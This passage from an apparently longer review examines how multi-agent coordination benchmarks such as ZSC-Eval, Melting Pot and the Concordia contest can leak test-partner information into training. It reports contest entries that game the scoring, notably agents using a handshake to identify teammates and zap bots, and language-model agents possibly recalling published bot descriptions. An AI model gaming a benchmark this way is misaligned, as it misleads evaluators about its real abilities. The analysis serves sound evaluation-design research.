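A later study, *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), found a less reassuring pattern in Coordination Ring. It introduced an agent, CooT, that reads a record of recent episodes with its partner and predicts what the best response would do. The researchers tested CooT with ten partners selected by ZSC-Eval's procedure, all of which had finished training. Then 36 people played with CooT and three other agents, one of which imitated best responses without a record of earlier episodes.

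| Agent | BR-Prox, test partners | Return, test partners | Return, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 0.49 ± 0.10 | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 40.5 ± 5.2 |
| MEP | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 53.0 ± 5.1 |
| CooT | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 38.3 ± 3.7 | 63.5 ± 9.5 |
| Imitator of best responses | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 26.2 ± 1.8 | 51.0 ± 3.8 |

HSP had the highest score with the test partners and the lowest return with people. The rank correlation between the two columns of returns is −0.40, but it means little because the returns of HSP, MEP and CooT with the test partners were too close to rank. The comparison between HSP and the imitator is more informative, because HSP was well ahead with the test partners but about ten points behind with people.

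The two human studies are compatible. In both, MEP did better than HSP with people in Coordination Ring. Unlike in the earlier study, participants in the later one played eight rounds in a row with each agent, which gave them time to adapt to it. ZSC-Eval's partners have fixed policies, so they can't learn between episodes. An agent with simple, predictable habits might do well with people who can learn those habits and still do badly with partners that can't. That could explain the imitator's results, though Wang, Chuang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

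Chance in training also affects the scores. HSP's return with the test partners had a standard deviation of 10 points across just three training runs, so a human study that uses one run per method could easily misjudge HSP. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and drew each agent at random from eight training runs of its method. This is sensible because it gives one lucky run much less influence on the ranking.

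Researchers still use several kinds of test partner side by side. The evaluation in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes agents trained by other methods, agents that imitate humans, and people. It is an open question whether rankings from artificial partners hold for people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) outlines a human study to check whether cross-play rankings do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that event-based rewards may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet in use.

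### The 2024 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran all seven methods in nine Overcooked layouts and trained the population-based ones with three population sizes. In the resulting 27 comparisons, HSP ranked first 13 times, MEP ranked first eight times, and self-play ranked last 22 times. Most of the methods clearly outperform self-play, but their ranking varies by layout.

The methods scored about the same in two of the older layouts, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, and self-play did well in both. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little the cooks share in these kitchens, which leaves few strategies to coordinate on. The methods differed more in Blocked Corridor and in Bothway Coordination, where both cooks can reach onions and pots but only one can reach the plates and the serving area.

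The CooT study found much the same. In Asymmetric Advantages, HSP, MEP and CooT all scored between 0.61 and 0.63. In Bothway Coordination, MEP scored 0.20, HSP 0.53 and CooT 0.96. An average over both kinds of layout would understate how much the methods differ in layouts that require more coordination.

Adding recipes also increased the differences. In the multi-recipe kitchens, the cooks can make up to five kinds of soup, with different cooking times and rewards. Larger training populations brought a clear improvement only in these kitchens, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that they require more strategies. The results from CooT fit this. The four agents in the table above ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 in the ordinary Coordination Ring, and from 0.10 to 0.50 in the multi-recipe version. But a harder task can also separate agents by how well they cook with any partner, so a wide spread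 of scores is useful for ranking methods but doesn't prove that the ranking reflects coordination.

When Wang and colleagues split the test partners at the median of their self-play returns, the methods scored lower on BR-Prox with the more skilled half. Larger training populations also helped less with this half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the methods don't produce enough varied experts to train with.

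This finding means that the agents missed a larger share of the achievable score with experts, but they didn't necessarily make less soup. Suppose an agent earns 150 points with an expert whose best response earns 300, and 100 points with a less skilled partner whose best response earns 150. The agent earns more with the expert, but its ratio is lower, at 0.5 against 0.67.

The football results show that a ranking may mean little without its uncertainty. Wang and colleagues trained each method three times and tested it with 168 combinations of partners. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

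| Method | BR-Prox | Goals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 0.81 (0.75–0.89) | 0.40 (0.37–0.45) |
| HSP | 0.80 (0.72–0.88) | 0.40 (0.36–0.44) |
| FCP | 0.78 (0.72–0.85) | 0.38 (0.35–0.43) |
| MEP | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.38 (0.36–0.42) |
| COLE | 0.75 (0.69–0.84) | 0.36 (0.33–0.42) |
| E3T | 0.66 (0.59–0.74) | 0.31 (0.29–0.37) |
| Self-play | 0.20 (0.14–0.24) | 0.09 (0.07–0.12) |

In the football results, self-play is clearly the worst, and E3T is probably behind the leaders. The intervals for the top five overlap so much that their order could easily change in another experiment. Wang and colleagues describe the ranks as similar to those in Overcooked, but the football data can't confirm that for the top five.

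The table also shows roughly how well the best responses scored. If 0.40 goals per episode corresponds to a BR-Prox of about 0.80, the best responses scored about 0.5 goals per episode. Stronger best responses would lower every BR-Prox in the table, even if the ego agents played exactly the same way.

### Is Overcooked a good test of coordination?

Even a perfectly measured BR-Prox would be only as informative as the game used to measure it. Gessler and colleagues trained agents from varied starting states and attributed most Overcooked failures to unfamiliar states. They illustrate their view with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob has to guess the animal from the bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the answer.

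Alice and Bob do not need to agree on anything, because the rule is the same for every button. Yet agents from separate self-play runs fail when paired, because each Bob has learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used to light and guesses badly when he sees a new one. A Bob who trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice. Someone who saw only the cross-play results would have suspected a clash of conventions.

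Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to create games in which conventions do matter. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button to show the recipe to the other, for a small penalty. Self-play pairs avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, but new partners haven't learned the code.

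In the simpler layout of this kind, self-play agents averaged 154 with their own partners and −55 with agents from other runs. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Varied starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. But in a layout where a cook can learn the recipe by watching which ingredient its partner uses, varied starting states raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar states caused part of the low cross-play score there.

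*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* makes a different criticism of Overcooked, that it is too complex to isolate basic coordination skills in agents built on language models, and uses much simpler games instead. Both criticisms can be right, because an Overcooked agent has to learn a lot about walking, carrying and timing but, in many layouts, needs to agree on very little with its partner.

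Gessler and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to ZSC-Eval, because their test partners were other self-play agents trained on the ordinary reward. ZSC-Eval's partners have preferences, and if one refuses to serve soup, the agent has to divide the work differently. It may be able to do so without understanding its partner. If it has practised in enough different states, it can see a finished soup in the pot and serve it without working out why its partner hasn't. Such practice is less likely to be enough in a narrow loop, where the agent has to predict which way its partner will turn.

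*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) offers some evidence that varied states matter. It trained a single policy on a huge range of computer-generated kitchens instead of with a varied population of partners. In cross-play, this policy did better than agents trained with varied partners. The kitchens may have helped by exposing the agent to more states, but they may also have kept it from learning habits that only work in one kitchen.

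Researchers could test what ZSC-Eval measures directly by pairing Gessler and colleagues' agents, which were trained from varied starting states, with its partner pool. If these agents scored as well as HSP in a layout, a high BR-Prox in that layout would be weak evidence that an agent can adapt to its partner's preferences.

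## How can knowledge of the test partners reach training?

A held-out partner is a fair test of an agent only if information about that partner played no part in making the agent. Leakage is any way such information gets in. The obvious way is to train the agent with the test bots. But designers can also read descriptions of the bots, choose between agents by their test scores, or make training partners with the same method as the test partners. In cross-play, an agent may even be tested with its own training partners. Of these, only training with the test bots clearly breaks Melting Pot's rules.

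### Training on the test bots

Melting Pot's code and bots are public. In *Melting Pot Testing*, a question on the project's GitHub page, LukasSchaefer (2021) pointed to a folder of saved agent models and asked how to run the test. Joel Leibo of DeepMind confirmed that each scenario already contains its background population. If a scenario has three focal agents and five bots, the software presents it as a game for three players and runs the bots itself.

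This makes both testing and cheating convenient. A training program written for a three-player game should need few changes to run on such a scenario, and exploiters are allowed to train this way. Agapiou and colleagues ask only that researchers "do not cheat by training their agents on the test set", and Melting Pot evaluates only the finished agents. Readers therefore have to trust researchers about which games the agents played in training and how many versions the researchers discarded.

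Scores alone can't show whether an agent cheated. In Stag Hunt, exploiters earned about twice as much as selfish agents when paired with bots that play stag, but a very good agent might do as well without cheating. In Clean Up, exploiters earned nothing with the free riders they had trained with, so a low score doesn't rule out cheating.

A better check would be to train new bots with the same rewards and the same kinds of training partners as the official ones. An agent that had memorised the quirks of the official free riders should do worse with the new ones, while one that had learned to cope with free riding should do about as well. This check would not detect an agent whose designers had prepared it for free riders in general.

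### Designing an agent around the descriptions

Designers can prepare agents for a bot without running it, by reading a description of what it does. Melting Pot's protocol treats the bots as unknown during training, but Agapiou and colleagues describe the test scenarios in the same report as the protocol. For one Allelopathic Harvest scenario, they say that the bots plant green berries and that the focal agents must go along with this.

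A researcher could write imitations of the bots from these descriptions, using the puppet method explained in the same report, and train an agent with the imitations. This arguably complies with the rules, because the agent never trains with an official bot, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it plays with unfamiliar partners. ZSC-Eval's partners are just as easy to imitate, because Wang and colleagues publish the commands that train them and, for football, a list of all 38 combinations of reward weights.

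The designers of a method sometimes write its test partners too. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduces HSP and tests it with hand-written scripts as partners. One kitchen, Distant Tomato, takes orders for onion soup and tomato soup, but tomato soup requires more walking. Paired with a script that only puts tomatoes in pots, HSP averaged 277.9 points, while FCP, MEP and TrajeDi averaged between 15.6 and 23.3.

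HSP's training partners could get a bonus of 10 or 20 for taking a tomato, but at most 5 for taking an onion, so many of them probably preferred tomatoes. The other methods' partners had all trained on the ordinary reward, which favours onion soup. The experiment supports the designers' claim that agents need practice with partners who have preferences. It doesn't show how HSP would cope with a preference its designers hadn't anticipated.

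HSP's designers did check that their scripts differed from the training partners. They paired every script and every preference-trained partner with the HSP agent, counted events, and calculated how far each one was from its nearest neighbour in the combined set:

$$D(\pi)=\min_{\pi'\neq\pi}\sum_k c_k\,\big|E_k(\pi)-E_k(\pi')\big|$$

Here E_k(π) is the average number of times event k happens when partner π plays with the HSP agent, and c_k stops frequent events from dominating. In Distant Tomato, the average distance was 1.90 for the scripts and 0.70 for the training partners. In Counter Circuit, the two averages were closer, at 0.73 and 0.56.

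A script's nearest neighbour may be another script, so the nearest training partner is at least this far away. HSP therefore probably did not train with a close copy of the tomato script, but the script could be an extreme version of a training partner's habit. Since these distances are averages, one script could also have closely resembled a training partner.

### Choosing by test score

Suppose a researcher has ten versions of an agent, all equally good with partners in general. With any particular pool of partners, some versions do better than others by luck. If their average returns have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the ten will score about 7.7 points above the average. A researcher who publishes only that version reports an advantage that is due to luck and would disappear with a new pool of partners, even though no version trained with a test partner.

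Agapiou and colleagues tuned their algorithms for the 2022 benchmark without using test scores. They chose settings by how well agents did with the group they trained in and how well exploiters did. Exploiters train among the test bots, so the bots had some influence on the settings. This leakage is probably very weak, because a setting such as the learning rate can't give an agent information about when the turn-takers in Clean Up will switch jobs.

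The report also plots how saved versions of the agents scored in each test scenario as training went on. These curves show whether more training helps with unfamiliar partners. But a researcher who used them to decide when to stop training would be selecting agents by their test scores.

E3T trains an agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random actions. In ZSC-Eval's football test, Wang and colleagues tried four balances between the two, which produced BR-Prox scores of 0.60, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.66. E3T's score in the main results is also 0.66, matching the best of the four. They don't explain whether they chose the balance for the main results before or after seeing these scores. If they chose it afterwards, they gave E3T some help, but it still came sixth out of seven.

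Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping two pools of partners. They can compare versions on one pool as often as they like, and use the other only once, after they have made every choice.

### New seeds, familiar habits

A partner can be new to an agent without behaving in a new way. FCP trains with self-play agents. The papers that introduced FCP and at least three other methods also used self-play agents as test partners. These came from separate training runs, so no agent had met them before. But Wang and colleagues compared the events in two self-play pools made with different seeds and found that the pools behaved alike. Their MEP populations also behaved alike, even with different settings and network designs.

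In the narrow kitchen where cooks keep either left or right, an agent might train with five partners of each kind. Ten test partners trained from new seeds would also keep left or right, so the agent would already have practised with both habits. A good score would show that the agent can work out which kind of partner it has, but not that it can cope with a cook who stops in the middle of the aisle.

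The evidence that self-play pools are alike is limited, because the event counts don't record which way a cook walks. Two pools can also be alike as groups while their members play badly together, as Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents did in Counter Circuit. An agent trained with only one partner therefore has difficulty with partners from new seeds, but one trained with a large pool may already have encountered most of the habits that self-play produces.

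In Wang and colleagues' comparison with people, a familiar type of partner didn't improve FCP's rank. The familiar partners may still have raised its score, but several competing methods had also trained with partners that pursued the ordinary reward, so their scores may have risen too.

### HSP and ZSC-Eval

HSP shares much more with ZSC-Eval's test than a general training method does. It first trains 36 partners on random event-based rewards, each with a teammate that receives only the game's reward. It then selects 18 of them, repeatedly adding the partner that makes the group's event counts most varied. The HSP agent trains with these 18 partners and 18 MEP agents, which are six agents taken at three stages of training.

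ZSC-Eval makes its candidate partners in the same way, and Wang and colleagues describe the two constructions as analogous. They also based the main body of their code on HSP's and kept most of its training settings. The table compares the weights the two groups used. HSP's are from its three onion-only kitchens.

| Event | HSP's training partners | ZSC-Eval's test partners |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 10 |
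| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | −20, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Putting an ingredient in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 | −20, 0 |
| Standing still | – | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Weight on the game's own reward | 0, 1 | 0.1, 1 |

All five of HSP's events are in ZSC-Eval's list, but few of the complete rewards are the same. Of the 216 combinations HSP's weights allow, at most 15 also fit ZSC-Eval's values and its limit of three preferences. The differences can change a partner's incentives. An HSP partner with a weight of −10 for delivering soup still gains 10 points from each delivery if it receives the full game reward, while a ZSC-Eval partner with a weight of −20 gains nothing.

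Wang and colleagues name two main differences between their method and HSP. They restrict the rewards to encourage reasonable behaviour, and they select partners by BR-Div, which compares best responses, whereas HSP compares the events in each pair's play. These differences make it less likely that an HSP agent has trained with a near copy of a test partner. But HSP still trains with partners who like or avoid particular kitchen jobs, and the test consists of such partners.

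The overlap may be greater in the benchmark than in the original HSP study, because Wang and colleagues retrained HSP. Their published instructions for FCP, MEP and TrajeDi include a step for training the partners. The HSP instructions lack this step, and the user only sets how many preference-trained agents to include. This suggests that HSP may have drawn on the same candidates as the test, and the instructions include no step for removing the ones chosen as test partners.

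If HSP had taken 18 partners at random from Coordination Ring's 176 candidates, and ten of the candidates were test partners, it would have trained with about one test partner on average, with about a two in three chance of at least one. One or two familiar partners would barely change BR-Prox, since the score leaves out the highest quarter of the ratios. There may also have been no direct overlap, since Wang and colleagues' remark about different reward spaces implies separate sets of partners. Leoxxxxh's public collection has a folder for HSP's first-stage agents, and comparing those files with the test pool might show whether the sets overlapped.

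HSP ranked first in 48% of the benchmark's Overcooked comparisons, more often than MEP or any other method. If Wang and colleagues followed the original HSP method, half of HSP's training partners were MEP agents, so the main difference between the two methods is that the other half had preferences. Training with those partners may have taught HSP to adapt to partners in general, or it may have given HSP practice for this particular test, and the benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations.

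Results with other kinds of partner help separate the two explanations. With human partners, HSP ranked first in Counter Circuit but third in Coordination Ring. Results with hand-written scripts were similar. In Counter Circuit, HSP averaged 107.5 with a script that puts onions on every counter, compared with 88.9 for the best rival, and 78.5 with a script that puts dishes on every counter, compared with 57.2. In Coordination Ring, HSP was slightly behind MEP with the onion script and slightly ahead of TrajeDi with the dish script.

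HSP's advantage in Counter Circuit is probably real, because it also appeared with people and with scripted partners, which were not trained on any reward. Its advantage in Coordination Ring is more doubtful, because in the CooT study HSP ranked first with ZSC-Eval's partners but last with people. We would expect this pattern if knowledge of the test partners had leaked into training, but the people also had time to adapt to each agent, which may have affected the ranking.

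In football, HSP scored about the same as TrajeDi, FCP and MEP. If generating training partners the same way as the test partners always gave a large advantage, HSP should have scored higher. But the football populations had only nine partners, so HSP's training may have covered very few preferences.

A controlled experiment could measure how much familiar preferences help. Researchers would train two versions of HSP that differ only in their partners' preferences. Version A's partners would have preferences about onions and dishes, and version B's about filling pots and serving soup. Both versions would then play with new partners of both kinds. Suppose they got these invented BR-Prox scores:

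| Version | Partners with onion and dish preferences | Partners with pot and serving preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The benefit of familiar preferences is the average advantage of the version that trained with them:

$$\tfrac12\big[(0.70-0.60)+(0.65-0.55)\big]=0.10$$

Each subtraction compares two agents with the same partners, so it doesn't matter if one kind of partner is harder to play with. MEP should be tested the same way. If it scored 0.50 with both kinds of partner, HSP would still be ahead with unfamiliar preferences, with scores of 0.60 and 0.55. That part of its advantage would reflect a more general ability to adapt.

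### Meeting training partners in cross-play

Researchers often compare methods by pairing each method's agents with the other methods' agents and training partners. Wang and colleagues list MAZE, COLE and E3T among the methods tested with agents from ZSC methods. Average cross-play excludes self-pairings, but it still includes training partners unless researchers remove them separately.

Removing each agent's own training partners from its test can distort the ranking. Suppose methods A, B and C produce equally good agents, and every agent scores 80 with A's training partners, 60 with B's and 40 with C's. After the removal, A's agent averages 50, B's averages 60 and C's averages 70. C appears to be the best method only because its agent avoids the most difficult partners. All three agents should play with the same partners, and none of the methods should have used those partners in training.

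### Language models and published text

An agent trained from scratch has no information about the test partners unless its designers include it in training. A language model's training text, however, may include the published papers, code and scenario descriptions. In Clean Up, for instance, the model could learn from this text that some bots take turns and that others clean only when enough players join them. This can happen unintentionally, even if the model's instructions contain no information about the bots.

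A model can't learn a bot's exact policy from this text, because the bot is a neural network stored as a file of numbers. The model would also have to work out which scenario it was in, but knowing the short list of possible bots would make that much easier. The descriptions sometimes also include the best response.

Cross and colleagues compared their GPT-4 agent with PlanReAct and OPRE. PlanReAct used the same language model, so it had the same training text to draw on. Recall alone is therefore unlikely to explain the full agent's large lead over PlanReAct, although asking the model to guess at other players' habits might have helped it recall the descriptions. OPRE learned only by playing, so the comparison with OPRE does not control for this kind of leakage.

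Researchers can test for recall of published descriptions by renaming the game and its objects. If the score falls, the model may have relied on those descriptions or on ordinary knowledge about rivers and pollution. Changing a bot's hidden rule is a clearer test. Researchers could make Clean Up's turn-takers switch jobs after 170 steps, instead of after 250 or 200 as in the two published versions. An agent that repeatedly prepared for a switch at step 200 or 250 before it had seen one would probably be using knowledge from outside the game.

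### Signs of leakage and remedies

| Route | How it may show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test bots | The agent does worse with new bots made by the same recipe | Test with unpublished bots |
| Designing around the descriptions | The agent copes with the described habits but not with others | Have other people write new partners after the agent is finished |
| Choosing by test score | The advantage shrinks with a second pool | Choose with one pool and test once with another |
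| Using the same generator for training and test partners | The agent's lead shrinks with partners made in another way | Measure how similar the pools are, and add scripts or people |
| Meeting training partners in cross-play | Returns are higher with the agent's own training partners | Give every agent the same partners, none of them from any method's training |
| Published text in a language model's training | The agent anticipates a bot's behaviour before seeing it | Change the bots' hidden rules |

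## What happens when the test partners are kept secret?

Melting Pot's rule against training with the test bots depends on trust. Contest organisers can avoid relying on trust by making new scenarios, keeping them private and running the submitted agents themselves. The 2023 Melting Pot contest worked this way and attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams.

The organisers chose four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens, and Territory: Rooms. In Territory, nine players claim walls by painting them their own colour, and can break through walls into other players' rooms. Players who are zapped out never return, so an agent that removes its neighbours can take over their walls. Each team submitted a focal population for every substrate. The table shows the contest's three phases, as Trivedi and colleagues report them.

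| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice (ten days) | 12 of the 51 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams had the code and the bots for the 22 public scenarios and could use them however they liked, including training with the bots, which Melting Pot's usual rules forbid. In the practice phase, teams saw their scores in 12 hidden scenarios, but not the bots, and could keep changing their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted.

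A score above 1 meant that a submission beat the best baseline. Trivedi and colleagues say they took the baseline scores from the 2022 report on Melting Pot 2.0. That report can't have covered 51 new scenarios, so the organisers presumably ran the baselines again.

### New partners of familiar kinds

The final's 51 scenarios included the 12 practice scenarios, so teams had already received feedback on 24% of them. If a team used this feedback to raise its average on those 12 by 0.10 without improving on the other 39, its overall average would rise by about 0.02. That could make two closely ranked teams change places, but it wouldn't turn a poor agent into a leading one. The organisers could have removed the effect by ranking teams on only the other 39 scenarios.

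The similarity between the hidden and public scenarios matters more. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* says both sets came "from the same distribution". The organisers varied the number of focal agents, which side was in the majority, and whether the bots reciprocated, followed a convention, or did some of each. But Clean Up's public scenarios already included altruists, free riders, turn-takers and several kinds of reciprocator, so a team that prepared for all of these had probably practised with most of the behaviours in the hidden set.

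Some hidden scenarios may have reused public bots in new combinations, since Trivedi and colleagues say the contest's bots were either identical to the original ones or made by the same process. They also acknowledge that the final scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than they expected. The contest therefore tested agents with new partners of familiar kinds. It could reveal that an agent had memorised exactly when certain bots switch jobs, but it provided little evidence of how an agent would handle partner behaviour its designers had never read about.

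In each phase, eight teams beat the baseline, but this doesn't show that good public scores carried over to the hidden scenarios, because they may not have been the same eight teams. A team that scored 1.6 in the public scenarios and 1.05 in the hidden ones would also count as a success both times, despite losing a third of its score. The baselines may have performed worse on one set of scenarios than the other, which would have made them easier to beat there.

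We would need each submission's score in both the public and held-out scenarios to check whether scores carried over. Trivedi and colleagues chart the final scores of the top 12 teams, but neither their paper nor its appendix gives those teams' scores in the public scenarios.

### The winning team wrote rules

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game instead of training its agents. In Clean Up, the agents start by walking to the west wall and standing side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others in the line become harvesters.

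Marlshmallows avoided Melting Pot's penalty for a fixed division of labour by assigning jobs after the episode had started. All the agents ran the same program, so any group of them could form a line and divide the work. One cleaner could leave for the orchard after seeing at least two other players in the water, and the other after seeing at least three. If a single bot joined the two cleaners, only one of them would leave. A cleaner that had gone to harvest came back if it saw no apples for three steps.

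Another team, monkey_king, also wrote rules and used the line to count teammates. With two focal agents, one harvested and the other cleaned only when necessary. With three, one always cleaned and two harvested. With four or more, one always cleaned, one cleaned when necessary, and the rest harvested.

In Territory, the Marlshmallows agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the beam that claims walls. They use this sequence to recognise each other, and they treat any neighbour that doesn't perform it as a bot and try to zap it. Trivedi and colleagues describe a video of submitted agents in which two focal agents kill the only bot and then share the territory.

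Keeping the bots secret doesn't prevent this tactic, because the designer only needs to know that the bots won't perform the handshake. The tactic works because the contest's score counts only the focal agents' returns. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, especially when the teams had written rules instead of training agents. The researchers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, but they hadn't accounted for hand-written agents.

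The winning entry also performed unevenly across games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it tended to collect red tokens, which stand for defection, and had no handshake to stop its agents from defecting against each other. It was the weakest in that game of the eight submissions that Trivedi and colleagues analysed in detail. They concluded that ranking teams separately in each game would have stopped a team from winning by doing very well in only a few.

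Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of the hand-written rules to repeated adjustment. The games are easy to understand, so a designer can watch some episodes and fix mistakes. They suggest that trained agents might do better in games with more complicated rules. A hand-written program that copes with strangers is still useful, but its score is evidence of how well the designer understood the game, not of how well a learning algorithm prepares agents for strangers, which is what Melting Pot was built to measure.

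The teams that trained their agents also relied on their knowledge of the games. In Clean Up, Tess-v1 rewarded recent cleaners whenever anyone ate an apple. In Allelopathic Harvest, it rewarded agents for planting red berries and for zapping anyone who planted another colour. After some self-play, everyone planted red and the agents unlearned zapping, so the team gave half of the 16 slots to agents that acted at random.

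A team called rookie planned to have its Allelopathic Harvest agents recognise each other by turning blue, an unpopular colour. But the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, discovered the mistake on the last day, and did badly in that game.

MeltingTeam tried training with bots from the public scenarios. It found no significant benefit and dropped the idea, partly because technical difficulties slowed training. This is only one team's experience, but it suggests that access to the test bots isn't always a large advantage.

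### Predicting the scores

If the hidden scenarios were variations on a few basic types, a rough description of each should be enough to predict how well an agent will do. Trivedi and colleagues tested this with the 51 final scores of each of the eight submissions. They described each scenario by its game, its mode (resident or visitor), and whether it required defence or flexibility.

They compared two models. The first used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and learned from all eight submissions together. The second, called a measurement layout, estimated a set of abilities for each submission and compared them with the scenario's demands. Leaving out its noise term, its prediction is

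$$\text{score}\approx\prod_k\sigma(a_k-d_k)$$

where aₖ is the submission's ability of type k, dₖ is the scenario's demand for that ability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the factors multiply, an agent can't make up for a serious weakness with a strength elsewhere. Factors of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a predicted score of 0.18.

The researchers fitted the measurement layout and XGBoost to 90% of the scores and used them to predict the rest. Their baseline always predicted each submission's own average score. Averaged over the eight submissions, the mean squared error was 0.055 for the baseline, 0.026 for the measurement layout and 0.013 for XGBoost. The appendix gives these averages as 0.042, 0.025 and 0.012, which don't match its own rows. On the 0-to-1 score scale, XGBoost's typical error was about 0.11, compared with 0.23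 for the baseline.

These results fit the organisers' suspicion that the hidden scenarios weren't very novel, but they don't prove it. XGBoost could learn how hard a scenario was from the other submissions' scores in it. It may also have relied on general differences between the games, since two of its three most important features were whether the game was Clean Up and whether it was Territory. A stricter test would leave out every scenario with a certain type of bot, such as turn-takers, and then predict the scores in them.

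### The Concordia contest

Several of the same organisers ran a successor contest for agents built on language models at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is software for simulating worlds in which agents speak and act in writing and a "Game Master" decides what happens. In the contest's five substrates, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, friends choose a pub, and reality-show contestants play games such as Stag Hunt.

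All the agents in the evaluation used Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the surrounding code, which controlled what the model read, what it remembered and what questions it had to answer, so no team could win by paying for a better model. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents.

Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, with at most one scored submission a day. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 hidden scenarios, which had new partners and also changed the time, the place and the number of players. A lower score there could therefore come from these other changes as well as from the new partners.

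Each score was scaled from 0, the lowest result theoretically possible in that scenario, to 1, the highest. This avoids Melting Pot's dependence on an exploiter that may fail to learn. The average score was 0.426, and only five agents clearly did better than the "rational agent" baseline. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about what current models can do.

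Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the public scenarios than in the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have overfitted to particular scenarios. But they don't publish the two sets of scores side by side, so it isn't clear how large the drop was or how many teams it affected.

The five top-ranked agents and the baseline then played with each other. The table shows their Elo ratings, which come from chess and estimate how often one competitor will beat another. The organisers calculated the two sets of ratings separately, so only the differences within a column are meaningful.

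| Agent | Hidden scenarios | Final cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind went from first to last, while Cgcal went from fourth to first. Under Elo, an agent rated Δ points above another has an expected chance of beating it of

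$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In the hidden scenarios, MegaMind's lead of 24 points over Cgcal corresponds to only a 53% chance of beating Cgcal. In the final, Cgcal's lead of 128 points corresponds to a 68% chance of beating MegaMind. The reversal is less dramatic than it looks, because the first ranking hardly separated the two agents. MegaMind's last place also depends on the rating system. Three other ranking methods also ranked Cgcal first, but they put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last.

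In this final stage, the partners came from rival teams, so a team couldn't learn the partners' habits from the organisers' descriptions. But during development, teams tried to learn about their rivals by watching the public leaderboard and guessing tactics from the agents' names, which led a few teams to disguise their agents' names.

Some entrants again tried to recognise copies of their own agent. Secret AIgent had a mechanism for detecting clones, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found possible colluders. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26, both below the baseline. Recognising teammates is not enough to win, but we can't tell from two weak entries whether the tactic failed or the rest of each agent was poor.

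### Human-like partners behind a server

The organisers of both contests planned to release the hidden scenarios afterwards. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer benchmark for the card game Hanabi but kept its test partners private. These partners were meant to play like people but be cheaper to test with. An earlier study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), had tested Hanabi agents with real players, including experts with over 500 hours of practice, but there were so few games in each group that the standard errors were large.

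Dizdarević and colleagues made four artificial players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They used 147,621 games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. They first trained a network to imitate the human moves, and then improved it through self-play while penalising it for moving too far from the imitation. The training loss was

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{imitation}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

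Here L_game rewards good play, and D_KL measures how much the move probabilities of the finished player, or proxy, differ from those of the imitation. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

The second stage was necessary because the imitations were fragile. In three-player games, the two imitations scored zero in 76% and 66% of games, usually because the team ran out of lives. The finished proxies scored zero in less than 0.4%, but they were slightly worse at predicting human moves. In two-player games, their most likely move matched the human one 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitations. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the proxies with people, which would be the best check on how human-like the proxies are.

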